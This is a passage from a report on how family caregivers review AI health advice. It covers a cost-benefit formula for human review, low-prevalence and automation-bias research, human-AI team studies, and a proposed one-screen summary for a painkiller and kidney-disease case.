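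Researchers could test these causes. They could recruit people who already look after a relative and give them cases about someone in their care, with a wrong suggestion for some and no suggestion for others. They could run some sessions after a bad night and others after a good one, and let half the caregivers phone a friend who has not seen the advice. Each caregiver should also face a case in which the advice is right, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get an excellent score.

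## When a reviewer makes the outcome better or worse

A reviewer can catch most of the wrong advice she sees and still leave the patient worse off, because she may also reject advice that was right. Whether review helps depends on how often she accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice, how much harm each mistake does, and how much time and effort checking takes.

### The arithmetic of review

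Suppose a family receives many pieces of AI advice and one person reviews them all. Five quantities and a cost describe what happens:

- e is the share of the advice that is wrong.
- c is the share of the wrong advice that the reviewer catches.
- f is the share of the right advice that she wrongly overrides.
- H is the harm of a missed error, and L is the harm of a wrong override.
- k is the cost of one check, in time, worry or money.

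The net benefit of review, per piece of advice, is

e·c·H − (1 − e)·f·L − k

The first term is the harm she prevents and the second is the harm she causes.

In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 5% are wrong. She catches 60% of the wrong advice and overrides 5% of the right advice. On average, she removes 30 of the 50 errors but makes 47.5 of the 950 correct answers wrong, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 67.5.

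If a missed error and a wrong override do equal harm, this family would do better to follow the AI without checking. But if a missed error is ten times as harmful, and a wrong override counts as one unit of harm, total harm is 500 units without review and 247.5 with it. Review is then worthwhile as long as the burden of each check is equivalent to less than about a quarter of a unit.

Setting the net benefit to zero and ignoring k gives the highest f at which review still breaks even:

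f = e·c·H ÷ ((1 − e)·L)

With equal harms, this is 0.03 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2%. With missed errors ten times as harmful, it is about 32%.

The formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she catches. In the earlier example of the father with kidney disease, his daughter might correctly reject ibuprofen but then give him naproxen, another NSAID. If a third of the reviewer's catches ended this way, she would remove only 20 errors and the total would rise to 77.5.

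It also treats all errors as equally easy to catch. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught most spelling mistakes but missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot. If the dangerous medical errors are also hard to catch, a 60% catch rate protects the patient less than it seems to.

The ratio of H to L depends on what the advice says. If a chatbot tells a father that his baby's breathing can wait until Monday, missing an error could be fatal, while overriding correct advice would mean an unnecessary trip. If it tells him to go to hospital now, the harms are swapped, because missing an error would mean an unnecessary trip and overriding correct advice could be fatal. With the same catch and override rates, the reviewer would then prevent 30 units of harm and cause 475. A caregiver should therefore need much less reason to override "wait" than to override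 "go now".

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As models improve, e falls, and the reviewer has fewer errors to catch. She may also catch a smaller share of them, because people miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold.

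Experts can also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what they read. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six readers in the session.

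The two settings also differed in that the session was obviously a study. But radiologists would probably take more care with what looked like real patients, so rarity is the likelier explanation.

Slowing down may not be enough to catch rare errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several failed remedies, including a forced delay before people can answer. In its experiments, students searching for a rare letter among similar ones found it more often when the researchers mixed in extra examples, but mainly when the examples matched the letter they had to find. Similarly, a daughter who has just caught a chatbot recommending too high a dose will probably check the next dose more carefully, but may be no better at noticing a missing warning.

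Extra reviewers can fail too if they all expect the advice to be right. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When only 10% were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because voting improves accuracy only when most voters are right.

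These were visual searches for a known target. A caregiver who reads a chatbot's answer does not know whether it contains an error or what the error would look like. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to that situation, although its tasks had nothing to do with health. Participants supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but seeing a failure seems to make people careful for only a very short time.

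#### The effort of checking a reliable system

A reviewer also has less reason to make an effort when she expects to find no errors. At a 5% error rate, a daughter reads an average of 20 answers for each wrong one, and at 1% she reads 100. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that employers must therefore pay more to keep reviewers vigilant as AI improves, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. The daughter is unpaid, so she has to stay vigilant without that incentive.

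Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same problem and tests the model on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports that some recruiters had an AI that was about 99% accurate, some had one that was about 85% or 75% accurate, and some had none. Recruiters with the weaker AI were less likely to choose the candidate it recommended automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that those with better AI read the résumés less carefully and performed worse. The effect may be weaker at home, because a parent has more at stake than a recruiter.

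#### What happens as models improve

The table continues the invented example of 1,000 pieces of advice, with a missed error ten times as harmful as a wrong override. It leaves out the time and effort spent checking.

| Advice that is wrong | Errors caught | Right advice overridden | Errors without and with review | Harm without and with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 50 and 67.5 | 500 and 247.5 |
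| 1% | 60% | 5% | 10 and 53.5 | 100 and 89.5 |
| 1% | 40% | 5% | 10 and 55.5 | 100 and 109.5 |
| 1% | 40% | 3% | 10 and 35.7 | 100 and 89.7 |

The patient is better off with the better model in every case, but the reviewer adds much less. If her catch rate falls to 40%, she does more harm than good, unless she also becomes less ready to override the model. She might, because people who rarely see a problem also tend to raise fewer false alarms. In the study by Evans and colleagues, readers raised false alarms on 20% of healthy mammograms in routine work and 27% in the session, though that difference could be due to chance.

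A family that checks everything equally will get less from checking as models improve. It makes more sense to save the effort for advice where a mistake would be serious, especially reassuring advice about worrying symptoms.

### Human, AI and the two together

Experiments that pair people with AI can test whether people do better with AI than without it, or whether a person with AI does better than the AI alone. The first comparison matters to a mother deciding whether to consult a chatbot at all, and the second matters once she has its answer and wonders whether to second-guess it. The formula concerns the second comparison, for which the evidence is much less encouraging.

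In the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, in addition to their usual resources. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who had GPT-4 may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

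*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields, measuring differences between groups in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

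Two examples from Vaccaro and colleagues show how much the outcome depends on the reviewer. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People who sorted bird photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. By the formula, the bird group must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and the hotel group must have changed at least 5.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

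#### Results from 2025 and 2026

The pattern has held for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 comparisons, out of 1,955, that also tested the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits. The results also varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one use.

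Better design can narrow the gap between assisted physicians and the AI alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the physician's and listed where they disagreed. The 70 physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after forming their own view, and 85% when they saw its view first. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the AI alone and the assisted physicians was not statistically significant, but the trial scored only 30 answers from the AI alone and could have missed a modest difference.

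Although scores improved on average, some fell. Among physicians who consulted the AI second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The pattern was similar for treatment decisions. In a second trial by Goh's group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physicians using GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

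People who know less about the subject often gain most from AI help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for students without one. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans that matched guidelines 50.5% of the time before they saw AI advice and 70.0% afterwards. On specialist cases, the match rate rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. This study's scoring penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, which favours AI systems that list everything.

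It would be wrong to expect similar gains from caregivers. Medical students know the vocabulary and which findings matter, but the lay participants in Bean and colleagues' trial made no better choices with an LLM than without one.

A more knowledgeable reviewer does not always gain either. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, medical experts outperformed the model on 200 cases. With its help, they explained their diagnoses better and recognised uncertainty more often, but their diagnoses were hardly more accurate. One would have expected a larger improvement in accuracy from Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern.

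### Rejecting right advice

Wrong overrides get less attention than automation bias, but they can matter as much because most of a good system's advice is right. In the original example, raising the reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 80% would remove ten more errors, while lowering the rate at which she overrides correct advice from 5% to 3% would remove 19. The higher catch rate is still worth more if a missed error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override.

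Radiologists also rely too little on AI. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarizes the same study as showing that people discount AI when it is right. A reviewer can discount correct advice and also follow incorrect advice, so just telling her to trust the AI more or less would fix one problem and worsen the other.

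Repeated false alarms are a likely cause of wrong overrides at home. Hospital staff who see too many warnings start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Similarly, a father who has made three unnecessary trips because a chatbot was overcautious may ignore its fourth recommendation. Wrongly overriding advice does the most harm when the advice is alarming.

Short experiments can miss how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility. It proposes measuring the effect of first use separately from the effect of getting used to the tool. A caregiver who has used a chatbot for six months may catch errors and override advice at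 quite different rates from a volunteer in a one-hour session.

### Should people step back from some tasks?

These experiments may suggest that people should leave some decisions to the AI. If the AI does better alone than with a reviewer, the reviewer's attention could go elsewhere. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the researcher Alex Moehring suggests automating decisions where the AI is highly confident and giving people the harder ones. This requires confidence ratings that match the AI's accuracy, and chatbots' ratings often don't. In a related approach called selective prediction, a system withholds its output when its confidence is low.

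Caregivers can also step back by dividing the work with the AI. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory and does not prove that the division caused the improvement. For example, an app might calculate a child's dose from his weight. His father adds little by redoing the multiplication in his head, but he should check that he entered the weight in kilograms, not pounds.

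The other reading is that the experiments leave out what makes a reviewer useful. A vignette gives the person and the AI the same facts, which someone has already selected, so it is not surprising that the reviewer adds little. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases left out taking a history, examining the patient and choosing what to test.

Some evidence for this comes from clinicians. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* cites a study of outpatient care in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, found that AI systems often recommended treatment that matched the guidelines but did not account for reasons a particular patient should not have it. Teams of doctors more often took quality of life into account. In one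 of the studies it reviews, AI and doctors agreed less about patients aged 70 or over and those in poor general condition, who are also the most likely to depend on a caregiver.

The disagreement depends partly on whether the reviewer can tell the AI what she knows. A diagnosis is easy to type in, and the AI will probably use it better than she would, so it is better to ask her for such facts beforehand than to ask her to approve the answer.

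Some of what a caregiver knows is harder to pass on to a chatbot. A wife may see that her husband "isn't himself" before she can name a symptom, and nobody can tell the chatbot in advance that he will spit out the tablet. The experiments give caregivers good reason to stay out of calculations and of medical facts they cannot judge, but that reason doesn't extend to questions about the person, because none of the experiments tested caregivers with advice about someone they knew.

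### What a caregiver knows that the model does not

A caregiver knows the person's usual state, and many symptoms matter only if they differ from it. A chatbot may treat breathlessness on the stairs as normal for an old man, while his son knows that he climbed them easily last week. It may also treat noisy breathing as alarming in a child with a disability who always breathes that way, while her mother can tell an ordinary night from a bad one.

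She also knows parts of his history that aren't in any record. She may remember that a certain antibiotic made him confused, or that he stopped his water tablets months ago without telling his doctor. A chatbot connected to his record would find an active prescription and advise him as if he still took the tablets.

A caregiver may also know what the person would want. A woman with advanced cancer may prefer a clear head to complete pain relief. A daughter who has discussed this with her can reject a stronger dose without disputing what the chatbot wrote about the drug.

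Whether anyone can carry out the advice depends on circumstances at home. "Check on her every two hours overnight" is reasonable advice for a family that can take turns, but an 84-year-old man who lives alone with his wife may not manage it. He should not ignore the advice, because she may need to be observed, but he has reason to ask what else would keep her safe, which may mean going to hospital.

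This knowledge can also mislead. A wife who has watched her husband decline slowly may accept as normal what would alarm a visitor.

The effect of a caregiver's knowledge of the patient on the number of errors depends on how the caregiver uses it. Suppose a son reviews the same 1,000 pieces of advice but overrides the AI only when he can name a fact about his mother that it got wrong or did not have. He catches 18 of the 50 errors, far fewer than the earlier reviewer, but overrides only 1% of the 950 correct pieces of advice. The number of errors falls from 50 to 41.5, whereas it rose to 67.5 under the earlier reviewer.

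A caregiver who overrides a chatbot only when he can name a fact it missed does better than one who overrides more readily, as long as missed errors and wrong overrides are about equally harmful. Once a missed error is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a wrong override, overriding more readily prevents more harm. The stricter rule therefore suits everyday advice about diet or sleep. But if a chatbot tells a caregiver that his mother's chest pain can wait, he should call for help even if he cannot name a fact it missed.

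## What a caregiver needs to see

A caregiver can't tell which facts a chatbot missed unless he knows which facts it had. An ordinary answer about a sore knee rarely makes that clear. Such an answer lists common causes and treatments, then advises seeing a doctor if the pain gets worse.

Before acting on AI health advice, a caregiver has to judge whether it fits the person they care for, how bad it would be if the advice were wrong, how soon they must act, and whom they can ask. Information belongs on the screen if it helps with one of these judgements. Much of what chatbots write, such as background on how joints wear out, helps with none of them.

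### Whether the advice fits the person

To judge whether the advice fits the person, a caregiver needs to see which facts about the person the system used. The screen can show these in one line, such as "Man, 78, sore knee, no other illnesses mentioned." The daughter in the kidney case might read the last four words and remember that her father has kidney disease. If the system took a fact from a record, the screen should also show the record's date and whose it is, because the record may be out of date or may be the daughter's own.

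Showing the facts the system lacked is even more useful, because a gap is hard to notice in a fluent answer. But a chatbot knows almost nothing about the patient, so a full list would be pages long. The screen should show only the missing facts that could change the advice, and say why each one matters. If a daughter asks about her father's knee, for example, the screen could say, "Kidney function not known. Ibuprofen can be dangerous if it is poor." Without the reason, she would probably skip the line because she wouldn't see what kidneys have to do with her question.

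Caregivers notice some of these gaps themselves. Fu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *It Felt Like I Was Left in the Dark*, interviewed 11 people whose older relatives had been in intensive care. They then showed six of them (five, according to the paper's limitations section) a prototype that used mock data to lay out a timeline of a patient's stay, with an AI-written summary of each day's laboratory results. The caregivers liked the overview, but one wanted it to include the patient's earlier illnesses, and another wanted to know what the tests had found. A short summary can easily leave out the facts a reviewer would need to question it.

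### How bad a mistake would be, and how soon to act

Reasons against the advice help a caregiver judge how much harm it could do. They should appear next to the recommendation, because she may stop reading once she finds what she was looking for. The screen should also show whether she would notice the harm. For example, she might not notice kidney damage, so she can't safely give her father tablets that could cause it and wait to see if he has problems.

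Seeing the alternatives shows the caregiver what she would lose by rejecting the advice. If the screen lists only ibuprofen, rejecting it seems to mean leaving her father in pain. If it also lists paracetamol and its main caution, she can reject ibuprofen more easily. The screen should also warn her about close substitutes that carry the same danger, such as naproxen, or she may buy one of those instead.

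The recommended action needs a dose, a time limit and a point at which to stop. Caregivers often complain when these are missing. Huang, Cecil and colleagues, in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (2026), asked 191 people raising children in the United States to comment on a chatbot's answers. Of 415 negative comments, 120 were about answers that were too long or slow to reach the point, and 116 were about a lack of detail. These complaints are compatible because many of the people who asked for more detail wanted something specific, such as what to do now, which symptoms to watch for or when to seek help. Others wanted a source or a reason. One participant feared that a vague answer could keep parents at home when they should already have taken their child to the emergency room.

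Warning signs should be things a caregiver can observe, each with an action attached. For example, a caregiver can follow "if he passes much less urine than usual, call his doctor today" but can't use "watch for declining kidney function" at home.

### Whom to ask and where to check

A caregiver who is told only to consult a health professional still has to work out which one, how to reach them and what to say. For a question about tablets, a better screen would name a pharmacist and give a phone number, opening hours and a sentence to read out.

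The prototype in Fu and colleagues' study suggested questions for clinicians. One man said this would help because doctors mention more than he can remember. Such prompts could also help people who have stopped asking. Staff had told one woman that she would not understand the answer even if they explained it. But a prepared question can leave out the same facts that the chatbot lacked. If the daughter asks the pharmacist only how much ibuprofen to give for a sore knee, the pharmacist may not hear about the kidneys either, so the question should include those facts.

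Some caregivers want to check the advice themselves. Shi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design*, interviewed 16 current and former dementia caregivers while they tried Carey, a chatbot built on GPT-4o to support their mental health. Fifteen called it helpful. One of them, who looks after her father, said she would still want to go to an original source, such as a doctor or the Alzheimer's website, in case the chatbot had drawn on inaccurate information. She also wished it would ask her questions to keep her engaged.

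A source is useful to a caregiver only if she can open it and find the passage that supports the claim. A link to a famous organisation's home page makes the advice look better supported without letting her check it. She can usually tell whether a page supports the advice, but not whether the page is accurate. Huang and colleagues warn that some sites caregivers trust are not always accurate, and argue that chatbots should be responsible for vetting sources, rather than caregivers. For ibuprofen, the packet is a good source because the daughter already has it in her hand.

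### What to add for AI-selected advice

The arthritis app's message about ibuprofen came from a stock of approved messages, so citing another source for its wording would add little. The daughter needs to know why the app sent it to her father today. The screen could show, for example, "Sent because he recorded three sore days. Health profile last updated two years ago." The age of the profile gives her a reason to doubt that the message suits him.

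The message should also list who should not follow it. This list should come from the drug's label, not from the app's selection rules. If the developers forgot to exclude people with kidney disease, a list based on their rules would omit them too.

The daughter doesn't need to see all 199 messages that the app rejected, but one or two could help if they appear with the reasons for rejecting them. If the screen also showed "Not sent: reminder to avoid anti-inflammatory painkillers, because he has no kidney disease on file," she would see at once that the file is wrong, which she couldn't tell from the ibuprofen message. If the algorithm is more likely to pick messages that people tend to open, the screen should disclose that too. Otherwise she may assume that the app chose this one entirely for medical reasons.

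### What the FDA asks software to show clinicians

The FDA's January 2026 guidance lists what clinical decision support software should disclose to meet the fourth criterion, independent review by a clinician. These are recommendations, and developers may meet the criterion another way. The list is a useful starting point for caregivers, though it was not written for them. The right-hand column is this report's adaptation for caregivers.

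| What the FDA recommends showing a clinician | What a caregiver needs |
|---|---|
| The software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for | Whether it is meant for someone like this person |
| The medical information it requires, how to obtain it and how good the data must be | Questions she can answer at home, and what to do if she does not know |
| How developers built and tested it, including the data and the results of clinical studies | How often it is wrong on questions like this, and which groups nobody has tested it on |
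| Relevant facts about this patient, and what is unknown, such as missing or unexpected values | The same facts, with the reason each gap matters and what to do about it |

The last row needs the most work. In one of the FDA's examples, software for patients with chronic lung disease uses daily step counts to suggest follow-up, and reports how many days of data are missing so a clinician can decide whether the gap matters. A doctor who reads "kidney function: missing" knows to find out before recommending ibuprofen. The daughter may not, so the software should withhold the recommendation until she provides that information, or send her to a pharmacist.

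A caregiver needs far less information than a clinician about how developers built the software. A clinician can compare the patients in a validation study with her own, but a father whose baby is ill at night has little use for a description of the study. He does need to know if nobody has tested the software on babies. The FDA recommends giving clinicians the information most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available when appropriate, to avoid overloading them. Some caregivers in Huang and colleagues' survey similarly wanted a short answer with the option to ask for more.

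Caregivers need warning signs and a way to reach a clinician, but the FDA's four items include neither, presumably because a clinician knows the signs and is the person a worried family would call. The FDA mentions reasons against a treatment only in its examples. Software that ranks cancer drugs meets the criterion partly because it displays the warnings on each drug's label, while software that ranks depression treatments fails partly because it does not. A list for lay readers should include these warnings among its main items.

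The FDA considers a clinician unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for a critical, time-sensitive recommendation, however much the software discloses. A parent whose child is struggling to breathe has no more time than a clinician and less medical knowledge. In that case, the screen should first show only the instruction to call an ambulance.

### Satisfied caregivers can still miss errors

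Huang and colleagues' survey shows the uses and limits of designing the screen by asking caregivers which answers they prefer. They had GPT-4o answer 40 questions about common childhood infections, vetted by medical experts, in each of four styles: brief, formal, empathetic, and evidence-based with citations. Each caregiver rated six answers on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, which gave 1,146 ratings.

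Before seeing any answers, over 80% of the caregivers rated accuracy and credibility as highly important. Usefulness was the strongest predictor of satisfaction. In the survey, usefulness meant how well an answer dealt with the question, for example by guiding next steps or indicating urgency. Each extra point for usefulness multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53 (95% confidence interval 1.95 to 3.27) when the other ratings stayed the same. For example, one more point would raise a 50% chance of a higher rating to about 72%.

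Thoroughness came next, with an odds ratio of 2.15, followed by accuracy at 1.81 and readability and style at 1.75. Comprehensiveness, the breadth of topics an answer covered, had no significant effect (1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.33). Its overlap with thoroughness, which measured depth, may have hidden part of its effect. Each caregiver also gave all the ratings for an answer together, so someone who liked the answer may have rated it higher on everything.

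None of this shows whether caregivers could find a mistake. In the survey, "accuracy" meant how correct an answer seemed to them. Huang and colleagues had dropped two qualities, potential harm and agreement with clinical guidelines, because judging them takes medical expertise. The researchers also did not plant errors to see who would notice. The chatbot's advice to take ibuprofen with food might have scored very well because it is short, practical and easy to follow. Those qualities make any advice easier to act on, including bad advice.

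*Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that satisfaction with AI answers can rise without a measurable gain in accuracy. The study compared ordinary GPT-4o with a version whose prompts drew on 90 questions and answers about dementia care. Twelve raters judged the answers to 32 new questions. The study was open to family caregivers and to professionals with experience of dementia care. The raters found the enhanced version's answers more relevant, practical and satisfying, but its scores for accuracy, trustworthiness and safety were not significantly different. With so few raters, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

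Caregivers can also judge an AI by cues unrelated to its accuracy. One woman in Shi and colleagues' study thought Carey seemed more intelligent when it paused before replying, because she took the pause as a sign that it was thinking. Another woman said a delay made her doubt how Carey would handle something more urgent.

#### Disclaimers

Huang and colleagues report that disclaimers increased trust when the stakes were high and reduced confidence when they were low. Caregivers tended to welcome a warning about a dose or a potentially serious symptom, but some found a warning patronising when they had asked for basic facts. The conclusion is a reasonable reading of what caregivers wrote, but only 23 comments praised disclaimers and 18 complained about them, and the survey did not test the effect by varying which answers had disclaimers.

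A disclaimer that makes a chatbot seem responsible may create misplaced trust, so that a caregiver believes a wrong dose printed above it. A specific warning, such as "check this dose against the one on the packet for his weight", would at least give her a way to find the mistake.

### Explanations, sources and displayed uncertainty

An explanation helps a reviewer find an error only if it contains something she can check. "Ibuprofen reduces inflammation, a common cause of knee pain at his age" is true and sounds sensible, but it wouldn't make the daughter think of his kidneys, while "This assumes that his kidneys are healthy" would. A chatbot can easily write a true, sensible-sounding explanation for a wrong recommendation.

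In an early large test, explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased AI model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but the gap between those two drops could easily be chance. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays. The biased model's maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the clinicians mostly failed to use this clue.

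An explanation may also misrepresent how a system works. Many medical AI systems are too complex to inspect, so developers use a second, simpler model to approximate the reasons for each output. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study in which three neural networks classified brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease. All three were more than 82% accurate, but the same explanation method highlighted partly different brain regions for each. An LLM's account of its own answer has a similar weakness, because the account is also generated text, not a record of how the model reached the answer.

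There is still a case for giving reasons. Hildt also discusses a Danish trial in which software monitored emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. It detected more of them than the dispatchers did, yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases. The alerts came without reasons, and some researchers think that reasons would have made dispatchers trust the software more, which is plausible. But it also raised many false alarms, and an explanation that made every alert more convincing would have sent more ambulances to those as well. Dispatchers needed reasons that would help them tell true alerts from false ones.

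*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation was inconsistent. This supports showing sources to caregivers, though the participants were answering factual questions with nobody's health at stake. It also suggests that the contradiction in ChatGPT Health's asthma answer, which described warning signs but recommended waiting, could have helped an attentive reader.

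Showing a confidence score is less promising. Chatbots' scores are nearly always high, and even an accurate score can mislead. A system might report 95% confidence that ibuprofen relieves knee pain without having any information about the father's kidneys. The daughter would probably read "95%" as the chance that the tablet is right for him. A green light based on the same score would have the same flaw.

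Expressing doubt in words has worked better. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with it less and got more answers right. Further analysis suggested that they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

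The experiment is encouraging because it tested members of the public on medical questions. But a chatbot that adds "I'm not sure" to everything would probably lose the benefit, just as routine disclaimers annoyed some of the caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study. The daughter also can't learn what to check from general doubt, as she could from "I don't know whether he has kidney disease."

### When a summary repeats the omission

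The most obvious way to get a reviewable summary is to ask the chatbot to write one, but if its advice left out the father's kidneys, the summary may well leave them out too. The chatbot could write that it used his age and symptoms and that no important facts were missing. The daughter would see that the summary matched the advice and feel more confident.

The same thing can happen when the chatbot has the right information. Suppose it has access to the father's health record, which lists his kidney disease, but doesn't consider the diagnosis in its answer. If its summary includes only the facts that support its recommendation, anyone who reviews the summary without opening the record will probably miss the diagnosis too.

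A second model could check the first, but only if it is given the original record rather than the first model's summary. Even then, it might miss the same things. For common medicines, it would be safer for clinicians to write a fixed list of questions for each group of drugs. Ordinary software could then fill in the answers from the record and leave unknown ones visibly blank. The chatbot could put the questions into plain language but could not delete any of them, such as a question about kidney function.

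Somebody has to write and update the lists, and a list for painkillers does not help a parent who asks whether a baby's breathing sounds normal. A check based on a wrong entry in the record would still look complete, so the daughter should be able to see where each answer came from and correct it.

### A one-screen summary for the kidney case

The screen below is an untested example, and a clinician would have to review its wording before anyone used it. In it, a daughter has asked what her father can take for his sore knee and has not mentioned his kidneys. The questions under "Not known" come from a fixed list for anti-inflammatory painkillers.

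| Sore knee: before you give a painkiller | |
|---|---|
| What to do | Do not give ibuprofen or naproxen until a pharmacist or doctor has checked that they are safe for him. |
| Facts used | Man, 78, sore knee. You entered these today. |
| Not known | Kidney disease? Heart failure? Stomach ulcer? Blood pressure tablets? Blood thinner? The cause of the pain is also unknown. |
| Why this matters | These painkillers can damage his kidneys without early symptoms. They can also cause stomach bleeding. |
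| Another option | Paracetamol (acetaminophen), within the limits on the packet. Ask first if he has liver disease or drinks heavily. Check that his other medicines do not contain it. |
| Get help | Call an ambulance for chest pain, trouble breathing or vomiting blood. See a doctor today if the knee is hot and swollen, he has a fever or he cannot put weight on it. |
| Whom to ask | Your pharmacist, open until 9 pm (tap to call). Say: "He is 78 and has a sore knee. His illnesses are... He takes... Which painkiller is safe?" |
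| Check it yourself | Read the warnings on the ibuprofen packet (tap to open). |

The screen puts the instruction first because a tired caregiver may read no further. It leaves out background on arthritis, confidence scores and general disclaimers. If the daughter reports that her father has kidney disease, the software should remove ibuprofen from his options, since another warning would be easy to miss. If she does not know, the software should keep the question open until someone who knows answers it, because treating "don't know" as "no" would repeat the original mistake.

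This caution would lead some families to make an unnecessary call, because some 78-year-olds could safely take ibuprofen for a few days. If every screen told families to ring a pharmacist, they would soon stop ringing. The paracetamol line could also do harm if a reader took it as approval and skipped the question about liver disease.

Researchers could test the screen by showing it to some caregivers and an ordinary chatbot answer to others, using cases where ibuprofen is dangerous and cases where it is suitable. They should record which tablets each caregiver would give, and how often the screen discourages caregivers from giving a medicine that would have been safe. Asking caregivers which version they prefer would not show whether the screen protects patients' kidneys.

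## Which countermeasures reduce automation bias

A well-designed screen can show a caregiver a relevant question, such as one about the patient's kidneys, but the caregiver still has to stop and answer it. Researchers have tried to make reviewers more careful by flagging or hiding doubtful advice, having them decide before seeing the advice, slowing them down and training them. Most of these methods have reduced the harm from wrong advice in at least one experiment, but none has eliminated it, and some have led to new mistakes.

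### Warning the reviewer about a particular answer

Warnings about specific answers let a caregiver check those answers closely and spend less effort on the rest, which she can't do if she knows only that chatbots make mistakes.

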